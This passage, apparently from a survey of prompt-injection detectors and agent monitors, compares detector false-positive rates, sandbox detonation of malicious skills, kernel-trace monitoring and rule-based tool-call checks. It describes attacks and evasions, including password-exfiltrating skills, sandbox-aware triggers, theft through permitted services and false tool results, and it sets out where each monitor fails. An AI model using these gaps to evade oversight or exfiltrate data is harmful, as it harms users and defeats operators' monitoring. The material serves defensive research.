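Results on one agent benchmark are a better guide to results on the other. Liu ranked the detectors by false-positive rate on each and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.67, so roughly five in six pairs of detectors came in the same order both times. The rates themselves were much less stable. Prompt Guard 1 went from 31.9% on AgentDojo to 4.8% on τ-bench, and Prismor from 6.5% to 46.2%. A team can use such a benchmark to rule out the worst detectors, but needs its own agent's outputs to estimate how often a detector would interrupt its users. That estimate is fairly easy to make because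 it requires only benign outputs.

Activation probes have a similar weakness. Fomin tested the Llama probe on benign collections that weren't in its training data, and it flagged 0.4% of the general instructions in one but 17.4% of the business emails in another. An average over all benign text would hide this difference, which matters a lot for an agent that reads email.

### Harmless text about security

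Benign text can also be hard to classify because it discusses the same things as an attack. A developer's agent may read a bug report about prompt injection, for instance. Shire and Kim built part of PIDS-Bench to measure over-defence on such text.

The main collection has 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and most of it served as training data for three detectors. Two are fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, and the third is a logistic regression on word frequencies. The separate hard-benign set has 1,472 prompts and no attacks. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, selected because they mention topics such as security or system prompts. The other 600 were curated for the benchmark and include explanations of attacks, guardrail designs and role-play. Two annotators independently checked whether a sample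 of 200 hard-benign prompts were benign and disagreed on only one.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary test set | Public-source prompts flagged | Curated prompts flagged | Lowest public-source FPR with F1 ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |

The first three columns of results use a threshold of 0.5. For the last column, Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary test set and the false-positive rate on hard-benign prompts at 10% or lower. No threshold met both conditions for any of the three detectors, even though they trained each one five times with different random seeds.

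Adjusting the threshold doesn't help much because the false alarms score as high as real attacks. A threshold strict enough to remove them would also let many attacks through. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more, with very few in between. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the hard-benign labels, they could lower DistilBERT's false-positive rate to 5%, but it then caught only 78.9% of attacks. The failure therefore depends partly on the required F1, and an operator willing to miss about a fifth of attacks could lower the false-positive rate further.

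Vocabulary seems to cause some of the false alarms. In the word-frequency model, "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" were among the security-related words that most strongly raised the score. An agent's ordinary data may well mention tools and systems, which could raise false alarms. Shire and Kim also tried a fixed list of suspicious patterns, which caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 22.9% of the hard-benign prompts. They didn't inspect which features the two language models use, so vocabulary is only a plausible explanation for those models' false alarms.

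Formatting increases false positives, as it did in Liu's tests. When Shire and Kim put a sample of the hard-benign prompts inside JSON to imitate tool data, DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them, compared with 38.3% of the full hard-benign set in its original form.

### Training on more benign examples

One remedy is to add harmless security prompts to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 curated examples, none of which appeared in the test sets, and retrained both language models.

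| Detector | Curated prompts flagged, before and after | Public-source prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

The false alarms almost disappeared on curated text but mostly remained on public text. DistilBERT's smaller improvement on public text varied so much between training runs that it could be due to chance. F1 on the ordinary test set barely changed, so it would not have revealed either result.

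The added examples were much like the curated test prompts, and the models apparently learned to recognise that style rather than harmless discussion of attacks in general. A developer who tested only on curated prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Adding more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help, since the false-positive rate on public text did not fall steadily as the number of added examples rose from 100 to 419. Shire and Kim didn't try adding examples that resemble the public text, which seems more promising.

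The researchers investigated what makes the public prompts difficult. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those with an explicit instruction-like construction, such as a request to play a role, and 24.7% of the rest. The rate also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations that contributed nothing to the training data. The rates were 18.3% and 4.7% for the other two collections, which had supplied paraphrased benign examples for training. Each effect remained when the researchers controlled for the other.

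### From stress sets to ordinary traffic

The stress sets that Shire and Kim built can't show how often a detector would interrupt ordinary users, because that depends on how common such text is in a given application. If s is the share of benign traffic that resembles the hard-benign set, then

overall FPR = s × FPR on hard text + (1 − s) × FPR on other text.

DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of the harder, public-source prompts and 1.2% of benign prompts in the ordinary test set. If 1% of an application's traffic resembled the harder prompts, DeBERTa would flag about 1.5% of the traffic overall. It would flag about 7% for a security team's assistant, where 20% of traffic might resemble them. These estimates assume that the ordinary test set represents the remaining traffic, but its benign prompts are paraphrases written by a language model.

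The prompts are also all single messages in English. Most were written to a chatbot, and few look like the records an agent reads. This matters because a detector's false-positive rate can depend heavily on the kind of text it screens. On the public-source security prompts, two widely used detectors, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and ProtectAI v2, had similar false-positive rates of 10.2% and 8.3%. On the AgentDojo outputs in Liu's evaluation, ProtectAI v2's rate was about fifty times as high as Prompt Guard 2's.

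## Monitoring what the agent and its tools do

A behaviour monitor checks actions instead of text, so it would not have flagged the password confirmation that PIGuard flagged. In the weather example, it would flag a program that reads the private file and then sends data to an outside server, or a tool call that breaks a rule.

Some monitors run a skill or server in a sandbox (an isolated environment with no real secrets) before the user installs it. Others watch the agent during real work. A sandbox run can take minutes, and a successful attack does no damage there, but the run shows only what happened in a staged session. A live monitor covers the real task, but it must decide much faster to stop a harmful action in time.

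### A skill in the sandbox

*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) recounts that researchers ran browser extensions and voice-assistant apps in this way years before agent skills existed. Commercial sandboxes for skills are now available too. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes one, SandyClaw, which records the agent's actions, network requests and file writes, and decrypts the traffic inside the sandbox to look for stolen data.

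*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) describes SkillDetonate, a research system that runs a skill with an ordinary coding agent and bases its verdict on the recorded actions. Suppose it receives the trip-planning skill whose instructions tell the agent to give the user's saved passwords to an upload script. The scan has four steps.

1. The agent loads the skill and follows its instructions. If the skill writes a new instruction file along the way, SkillDetonate gives that file to the agent as well, because some malicious skills unpack their real instructions only when they run.
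2. SkillDetonate intercepts every attempt to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. A file on a list of sensitive ones, such as the password file, returns a unique label in place of its contents. Any other file appears not to exist.
3. SkillDetonate follows the label. A process that has read a sensitive file passes the mark to every file it writes afterwards, so encrypting the data doesn't remove the mark. The language model has seen only the label, so if the label appears in a later command, the data must have come from the sensitive file.
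4. SkillDetonate flags the skill if marked data reaches a network address that isn't on a trusted list. It also flags skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

In this case, the agent would read the label from the password file and pass it to the script, and the upload would send it to an outside server. SkillSpector's taint tracking would miss this version of the attack.

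The marks mainly reduce false alarms. When the researchers removed them and judged each skill by its final action alone, the detection rate fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many legitimate skills open a sensitive file or contact a server, and the marks show whether data from the file reached the server. A legitimate skill that logs in to a service with the user's key still looks just like theft unless the service is on the trusted list.

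### Synthetic and real malicious skills

The first test of SkillDetonate used 150 malicious and 50 benign synthetic skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms, for a total of 450 malicious and 150 benign items. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious items overall and at least 95% in each form. It also wrongly flagged three benign items, a false-positive rate of 2%, but with so few benign skills, the true rate could plausibly be above 5%.

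The other test used malicious skills collected from real registries. The researchers started with 703 but kept only the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of those 622, averaged over the same three forms. If the other 81 counted as misses, the detection rate for the original forms would fall from 87.6% to about 78%. This test included no benign skills, so the 2% false-positive rate applies only to the synthetic set.

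Most misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. Other skills needed a working server, account or key that the sandbox lacked, and a few runs exceeded the 900-second limit. A malicious skill can therefore look harmless because the sandboxed agent doesn't follow its instructions, while the user's own agent may be more likely to follow them.

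Truong-Le and colleagues deal with this by treating a refusal as possible evidence. They instruct their sandbox agent to skip dangerous actions and record what it skipped. A skipped command counts against the skill if the system can trace it to the skill's own files. A language model then reads the skill and the record of the run and gives a verdict.

In tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, the model caught 54 of 80 malicious skills when it read only each skill's content, and 63 when it also had the sandbox record. False alarms on the 60 benign skills fell from 21 to 5. Adding static findings raised the number caught to 68, with no further false alarms. The researchers caution that a single run without malicious behaviour doesn't show that a skill is benign.

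SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill. A user installing one skill could probably wait that long. Scanning all 67,453 skills in the ClawHub snapshot would take about 2,900 hours, or a little over a day with 100 sandboxes running in parallel.

Earlier studies saved time by running only the skills that static analysis had already picked out. In one study described in *Beyond Maliciousness*, researchers collected 98,380 skills and ran 4,287 of them (4.4%). But the sandbox then can't catch anything the static scan missed, which is where it would be most useful.

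### Nine vulnerable servers

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared static and dynamic analysis on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Static analysis detected risky capabilities in two of the servers, and dynamic analysis detected them in all nine.

The gap is very weak evidence of how the two approaches compare, because the static analyser can't read JavaScript. Of the nine servers, it flagged both of those written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript. A static analyser that supported JavaScript might have done as well as the sandbox.

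The dynamic result of nine out of nine is also less impressive than it looks. The program starts each server in a container, sends hostile inputs to its tools, and records the commands, file accesses and network connections that follow. It then combines its findings into a risk score from 0 to 100. Five of the JavaScript servers all scored 60.7, although their flaws ranged from planted injections to outdated software packages. The score probably depends more on something these servers have in common, such as how they start up, than on their flaws. Huang and colleagues tested no benign servers, so an ordinary JavaScript server might have scored 60.7 too.

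### Evidence from the kernel

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. These requests are called system calls. King and colleagues recorded them during the agent sessions described earlier, in which Cisco's rules for tool descriptions caught only 15.9% of the attacks from tampered servers.

Each session ran in its own container, with a tracing program attached to the agent and every process it started. The trace averaged about 3,500 events per session. The researchers also saved the tool list and the agent's transcript, and they trained several detectors on different combinations of this evidence.

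The most accurate detector on the tampered servers was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that saw only a short summary of the trace. The summary counts the calls of each type and the different files the programs accessed, and lists the network addresses they contacted and the paths of any temporary files. It includes nothing from the tool descriptions or the conversation. As with Liu's judges, the score comes from the probabilities the model gives to two words, here "malicious" and "benign".

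At a threshold of 0.5, this detector caught 98.1% of the 731 attack sessions and flagged 2.6% of the 1,140 other sessions. It caught 602 of the 615 attacks that Cisco's scanner had missed.

A false-positive rate of 2.6% would still be a burden in everyday use, because if one session in a thousand contained an attack, only about 4% of the alarms would be real. The detector also scores each session after it has ended, so an alarm can lead to an investigation but can't stop a theft.

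### How far the corpus supports the result

King and colleagues wrote the attacks, decided which sessions counted as attacks and trained the detectors, and each of these choices affects the comparison with Cisco's scanner.

Most importantly, the detector had trained on the same types of attack, while Cisco's rules were written for other examples. The researchers divided the corpus by session, so sessions from one malicious server version could appear in both the training and the test data.

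The researchers also ran a harder test on the whole corpus, leaving one family of attacks out of training each time. The Llama detector's average AUC on the left-out families was 0.922, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the individual attacks in its training data.

But some of that performance depended on particular addresses and file names. When the researchers replaced most of them with placeholders in both the training and the test data, the AUC fell to 0.759. When they replaced them only in the test data, it fell to 0.620. These lower figures are worrying because an attacker can easily change an address or a file name. But they may understate performance, because the placeholders also hide useful information about where the data went.

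A simpler detector gives some reassurance because it uses counts rather than addresses or file names, though some of those counts come from the tool list and transcript. This ensemble of decision trees caught 566 of the 615 attacks that Cisco's scanner missed, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. It too was trained on the same attack types.

Attacks that leave no sign in the recorded evidence can't lower the detection rate, because a session is labelled an attack only if a prewritten check finds the attack's effect in that evidence. For 70 of the 141 malicious designs in the corpus, the check uses only the kernel trace, which is also the detector's source of information. If a poisoned tool ran without leaving the expected sign, the researchers either dropped the session or labelled it a non-attack.

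The 602 out of 615 result shows that system calls can expose tampering that a tool's description doesn't reveal, but it is much weaker evidence of how many unfamiliar attacks the detector would catch on other people's machines.

A monitor that uses kernel evidence can still raise false alarms. At least one of the default rules in Falco, a widely used monitor for Linux servers, fired in every session tested, benign or malicious. The rules treat starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious on a server, but the coding agent in these sessions does both routinely.

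### Rules for tool calls

A monitor can also work one level higher, on the agent's tool calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each proposed call against written rules before the tool runs. A rule can depend on what has happened so far. For example, it might forbid a refund until someone has approved it and limit the amount to $42. ContrAgent turns each rule into a small state machine that advances with every call, so the check needs no language model and takes about 0.16 milliseconds.

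ContrAgent's main rule against prompt injection is based on where a value came from. Suppose the user asks for a summary of a web page, and text on the page tells the agent to email the summary to a stranger. The stranger's address appears in a tool output but not in the user's request, so ContrAgent treats it as untrusted and blocks the email unless the address is on a list of legitimate targets for the task. The list is necessary because legitimate requests can also depend on tool outputs, such as when a user asks the agent to pay the account named on an invoice.

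Xiao and colleagues applied these rules to recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 language models. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. With GPT-4o, under the benchmark's main attack, the ASR fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of its attack-free tasks, down from 72.6%. AgentDojo's text detector cut the ASR a little further, to about 8%, but caused the agent to fail many more tasks, as described earlier.

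In another version, the researchers derived the rules from the recorded attacks, which lowered the attack success rate across all models to 1.7%. They describe this version as a diagnostic because they tested the rules on those same attacks.

The main results also have a serious limitation, because no agent was running. The researchers replayed each recording up to the first blocked call, then counted the attack as stopped and the user's task as failed. A live agent might have tried the attacker's request again in a way the rules allowed, which would raise the attack success rate. It might also have recovered from a wrongly blocked call and finished the user's task.

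In a separate live test on customer-service procedures, ContrAgent reduced the share of permitted tasks that agents completed from 91% to 90%. This suggests that agents can usually find another way to complete a permitted task when an action is blocked, but the test included no injections.

The list of legitimate targets also gave ContrAgent an advantage, because the researchers built the list partly from AgentDojo's reference solutions to the tasks. A deployed agent has no such solutions, so its operator would have to build the list another way or accept more mistakes. ContrAgent's false-positive rate could be well above 0.8% for an assistant that often writes to new people.

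### Triggers that never occur in the sandbox

A malicious skill may wait for a certain date, account or kind of project before doing anything harmful. It may also check whether it is in a sandbox. Ordinary malware does this too, but a skill can also ask the agent to do the checking. *Cloak and Detonate* acknowledges that no sandbox is guaranteed to observe every such behaviour.

More runs help if the behaviour depends on chance, such as whether the agent happens to follow an instruction. If the harmful action occurs in half of all runs, three independent runs raise the chance of observing it from 50% to 87.5%. They also triple the cost and could raise a false-positive rate of 2% to nearly 6%. More runs will not reveal an action that depends on a condition the sandbox never meets.

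The researchers suggest more realistic environments, imitation online services, and an agent trained to follow every instruction in a skill, even those a normal agent would ignore. Such an agent would address the main cause of SkillDetonate's misses, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### Permitted actions and false answers

Monitors also have difficulty detecting attacks that need only actions the agent is allowed to take. A theft through a trusted file-sharing service would not break SkillDetonate's rule about network addresses. ContrAgent's rule about untrusted values depends on exact matches, so it can miss a value the model has rewritten. The rule also covers only values from tool outputs. In the shadowing attack on Cursor, the attacker's email address came from a tool description, so the rule would have missed it unless the operator had extended it to descriptions.

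Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 18% used a tool call whose arguments were all legitimate values. The other 82% involved no malicious call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others changed what it told the user.

Kernel monitoring also misses false tool results. King and colleagues list them among the attacks that leave no sign in any of their evidence, and count such sessions as non-attacks. Someone would have to compare the answer with another source to discover the problem.

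A kernel trace also covers only the machine where the monitor runs. If the weather server is on the attacker's computer, the monitor can record what the agent sends to it, but not what the server does with the data. King and colleagues' method needs a separate container for each session, so it doesn't yet work for agents built into desktop applications or code editors, where many people use them.

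## Why scores do not carry over from one test set to another

Several of the best results so far, such as Mattsson and colleagues' perfect scores on tool descriptions, came from detectors tested on data much like their training data. Text detectors have the same problem, which Fomin measured by leaving whole datasets out of training and Liu measured by running released detectors on three benchmarks.

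### Recognising the source instead of the attack

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled examples, training it on most of them and scoring it on the rest. This random split puts each example in only one of the two sets, but both sets contain examples from the same sources.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 business emails, all benign, and 1,000 attack prompts that people typed into a chatbot. She trains a classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the other 400. If the classifier learns to flag everything without a subject line, it will get all 400 right, although it has only learned to tell emails from chatbot prompts. On a new set of 100 poisoned emails and 100 harmless chatbot questions, its accuracy would fall to zero, because it would miss every attack and flag every question.

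Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not elsewhere. Adding more test examples from the same two sources doesn't reveal the shortcut. Neither does cross-validation, which repeats the random split until every example has been in the test portion once.

Real shortcuts can be harder to notice than a subject line. In the data Fomin used, two collections of password-extraction attacks share an identical system prompt, which gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal the password. All 10,114 of these examples are malicious, so a detector could classify them perfectly by recognising the system prompt, without using the user's message.

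### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin compiled 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training) as well as prompt injections, so the results concern malicious prompts in general. Fomin merged the two password collections for testing, which left 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious texts, five only benign ones, and six both.

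The detectors were activation probes, which Fomin tested with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO):

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Use it to score every text in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, then compute one AUC from all the scores.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. This means the chance of rating a random benign text as more suspicious than a random attack rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. The other three models also did worse under LODO.

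| Base model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The last gap should be nearer 17 points if the two AUCs beside it are right, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The LODO figures may also be slightly too high, because Fomin used LODO accuracy to choose which layer of each model to read.

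Pooling the scores could instead exaggerate the gap. The LODO figure compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and one probe may give consistently lower scores than another. The attacks it scores could then rank below benign texts from other datasets, even if it ranked the texts in its own dataset well.

Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids this problem, and accuracy still fell. For the six datasets that come with their own test sets, leaving each one out of training lowered accuracy on it by 1.2 to 25.4 points. On the password attacks, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the two figures for each dataset come from different samples.

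Datasets with only one label make shortcuts especially easy, but they don't explain the whole gap. The average gap was still 12.5 points on five of the datasets that contain both attacks and benign texts. In those datasets, a text's source doesn't determine its label, but a dataset's attacks may still share wording patterns that attacks elsewhere lack.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can underestimate how well a detector would perform in use. When Fomin left out the Enron business emails, nearly all the emails remaining in the training data contained attacks. The probe may therefore have learned to associate emails with attacks, which could explain its many false alarms on business emails. A developer whose training data included more harmless emails might see fewer false alarms.

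Leaving out one dataset at a time can also be too lenient a test if the training data includes another dataset built in much the same way. Leaving out a whole category of datasets at once, such as all the jailbreak collections, lowered the pooled AUC by a further 2.8 points.

The average also doesn't show how unpredictable the failures are. With InjecAgent left out, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of its attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Probes on a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, caught 28.7% or 64.8% depending on the layer. These rates all use a threshold of 0.5, so the Qwen probe might have caught some attacks at a lower one. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for both of the smaller models, so a developer who had seen only those scores would have had no warning that the Qwen probe would fail.

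### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin then tested whether shortcuts cause the gap. A shortcut can work only if the activations contain information about which dataset a text came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from the activations was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. The information is therefore available, but this doesn't show that the attack detector uses it.

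That classifier took as input the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as role-play or non-English text. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time.

Fomin trained a detector on these features and checked how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing from training:

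retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset) / (weight with all the data).

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data and 0.6 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.3. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

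Low retention shows that a feature's weight is unstable, but not necessarily that the feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, even a feature that genuinely recognises that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is left out. The larger password collection, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks, accounted for six of Llama's 14 unstable features.

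Removing all 14 unstable features barely changed the average AUC on the datasets with both labels, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Other features may carry the same information, or the unstable ones may never have mattered much.

Fomin found the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset and removed them before training the detector. Accuracy under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing fell by 1.75 points, compared with an average of 0.02 points when 16 random directions were removed. This suggests that the dataset-identifying directions did not contain only shortcuts, since removing shortcuts should have raised accuracy. The effect differed between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

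These directions evidently contain some information about attacks as well as datasets. A dataset's attacks are part of what makes it recognisable. For example, a feature that detects requests for a password helps identify the password collection, and it is also a good sign of an attack.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

The removal of those directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

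| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Set the unstable features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train the detector so that its features don't reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and benign texts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Give small datasets more weight, moderately | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give small datasets more weight, in full proportion | −1.0 |
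| Remove the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap for Llama, although that gap is in AUC and the changes are in accuracy. None of the changes is large on either scale. Adversarial training, the second remedy in the table, also gave unstable results, raising accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowering it on the password attacks by 9. Fomin didn't tune any of the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

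A more complex detector didn't help either. A small neural network trained on the same Llama activations had a LODO AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the simple probe.

Reweighting probably can't do much about datasets that contain only one label. A detector can't learn what a poisoned email looks like from a collection of benign emails, however heavily they are weighted. It needs new data with both labels from the same source.

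*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector, DeFuse, on data of this kind. Its benign and injected documents come from the same collections of text, so recognising the collection doesn't reveal the label. After training on Enron emails, DeFuse had an AUC of at least 0.9996 on the other collections, which included Hillary Clinton's emails, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The paper claims this only for documents cropped to 100 words, because the right threshold depends on length.

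The result suggests that a detector can work on new sources if its training data contains no easy shortcuts. But the test changed the documents around the attacks, not the kind of attack, and inserting one kind of attack into ordinary prose may leave a pattern that is easy to detect in any document.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) also reports good transfer, for a detector that distinguishes instructions that fit the user's task from those that don't. The detector did well when trained on four of a benchmark's eight domains, which include coding, shopping and messaging, and tested on the other four. Domains from one benchmark probably have more in common than two unrelated datasets would. The detector also did well on IHEval, an outside benchmark, which is stronger evidence of transfer. Poor transfer is therefore not inevitable, and how poor it appears depends on which data the researchers hold out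 from training.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Someone choosing among finished detectors may not care whether a published score is too high, as long as the detector with the best score is also the best one for their agent. Liu tested this by ranking fifteen released detectors on BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench by their detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

To compare the rankings, Liu again used Kendall's τ, which takes every possible pair of detectors and checks whether both rankings put the same one first. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders and there are n detectors without ties, then

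τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. Of these, 53 are in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo and 52 are in opposite orders, so Kendall's τ is 1/105, or about 0.01. The BIPIA ranking is therefore about as useful as a coin toss for guessing which of two detectors is better on AgentDojo.

The two agent benchmarks rank 67 pairs of detectors in the same order and 38 in opposite orders, which gives a τ of 0.28. That is a little better, but two unrelated rankings of fifteen detectors would give a τ at least that far from zero about 17% of the time. The 0.28 is also well below the τ of 0.67 for false-positive rates.

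| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard has the best score on BIPIA and the third worst on AgentDojo. This has misled people. Liu cites a 2025 comparison in which Mozilla.ai tested nine detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

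PIGuard flagged most of AgentDojo's attacks at its default threshold. The figure is only 2.1% here because some benign outputs score so high that a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes nearly every attack.

Akinrele and Gowda found similar changes in detectors they trained themselves. Their DeBERTa model caught 74% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on data from its training sources, but only 34% on a broader outside set of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. A simple detector based on word frequencies had the lowest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign texts) of all their models on data from the training sources, at 0.60, but the highest on an outside set of injections and NotInject prompts, at 0.81. The training set had only 694 prompts, and a larger one might give more consistent results.

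### Thresholds that do not carry over

Unlike Liu, who set a new threshold on each benchmark, an operator may have to keep one chosen elsewhere, which can make matters worse.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the benign prompts in one chatbot collection, then kept that threshold for other test sets. On BIPIA's benign emails and tables, ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 2.7%. The order was reversed on benign texts from a jailbreak collection, where ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.3% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19.6%.

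A fixed threshold can also make a working detector look ineffective. An LLM judge in the same study missed 80.5% of one group of BIPIA attacks, although its AUC on them was 0.909. It ranked attacks above benign documents fairly well, but most of the attacks scored below the old threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, so there was plenty of room to lower the threshold. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on the same attacks, which is worse than guessing, so a new threshold would not have helped.

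Fomin reports the same sensitivity for the Llama probe. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

### What the detectors had trained on

Liu looked for an explanation in the training data. Only two of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, come with enough information for an audit. PIGuard's developers published its training examples, so Liu searched them for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA document, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

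The search found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and coding answers, with or without an attack inserted). They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's official training half and 31% of its clean emails. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, so the real overlap could be greater.

None of the attacks in BIPIA's test half appeared in PIGuard's training data. PIGuard scored 95.1% on those attacks alone, and only slightly higher, 97.9%, when Liu included the training half. Training on one half and testing on the other is standard practice, but both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document, so the score mainly shows how PIGuard performs on material similar to its training data.

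PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, in short prompts that paired an attack with a generic task and were typically about 180 characters long. Liu's τ-bench test hides all 62 instructions inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing an attack that was not in it. Training on an attack's text apparently didn't help PIGuard detect that attack in a tool output.

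The comparison is only suggestive, because just nine attacks were new to PIGuard. If those nine happened to be easy, the comparison could miss a moderate benefit from having seen the others. A very large benefit seems unlikely.

Horizon-Labs showed the opposite pattern. It had the best detection rate on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in the five public datasets in its training data that contain injections in documents or tool responses. Its training data did share the form of the agent benchmarks' inputs, with instructions planted in structured tool output.

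Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. Consistent with this, when Liu kept the AgentDojo outputs but replaced the three attack templates with five others, detection rates at 1% FPR changed by no more than about 10 points. However, two of the five were variants of an original template, so the wording changed less than it would have with five entirely new ones. Moving to τ-bench, which changed the tools, the format and the attacks together, raised Sheltron's rate by 75 points and lowered Prismor's by 57.

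Some detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks, although its documentation describes training on agent inputs. The documentation for the two Prompt Guard 2 models mentions no such training, yet both caught more than half of the attacks on each agent benchmark. Meta may have trained them on agent data without mentioning it, or something else may explain their results.

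### Source or form

Fomin's and Liu's results point to two possible reasons for poor transfer. The detector may have learned to recognise which source a text came from, or it may have learned real signs of an attack but can find them only in the form of text it was trained on, such as short prompts. These explanations are hard to separate because a text's form often reveals its source, as the subject line did in the toy case.

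Biswas found that a detector can score the same instructions differently when they appear alone and when they come at the end of an ordinary document. ProtectAI v2's average score for harmlessly worded instructions fell from 0.523 alone to 0.070 in a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since the average score was 0.600 with 600 characters of neutral padding around the instructions, but 0.007 with the same amount of ordinary document text.

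This shows that surrounding text can cause a detector to miss an attack, as Liu's explanation predicts. But a source shortcut could produce the same result. If most documents in ProtectAI v2's training data were benign and most attacks were bare prompts, the model could have learned to classify documents as safe. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by testing a finished detector unless they know what it was trained on.

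In a controlled experiment, a researcher would train four copies of the same base model, each on a different dataset. All four datasets would have the same attacks and the same number of examples. Two would consist of short prompts and two of tool outputs. Within each pair, one dataset would take its attacks and benign texts from different sources, and the other would include every source text both with and without an attack. The researcher would then test all four detectors on tool outputs from a new source with new attacks.

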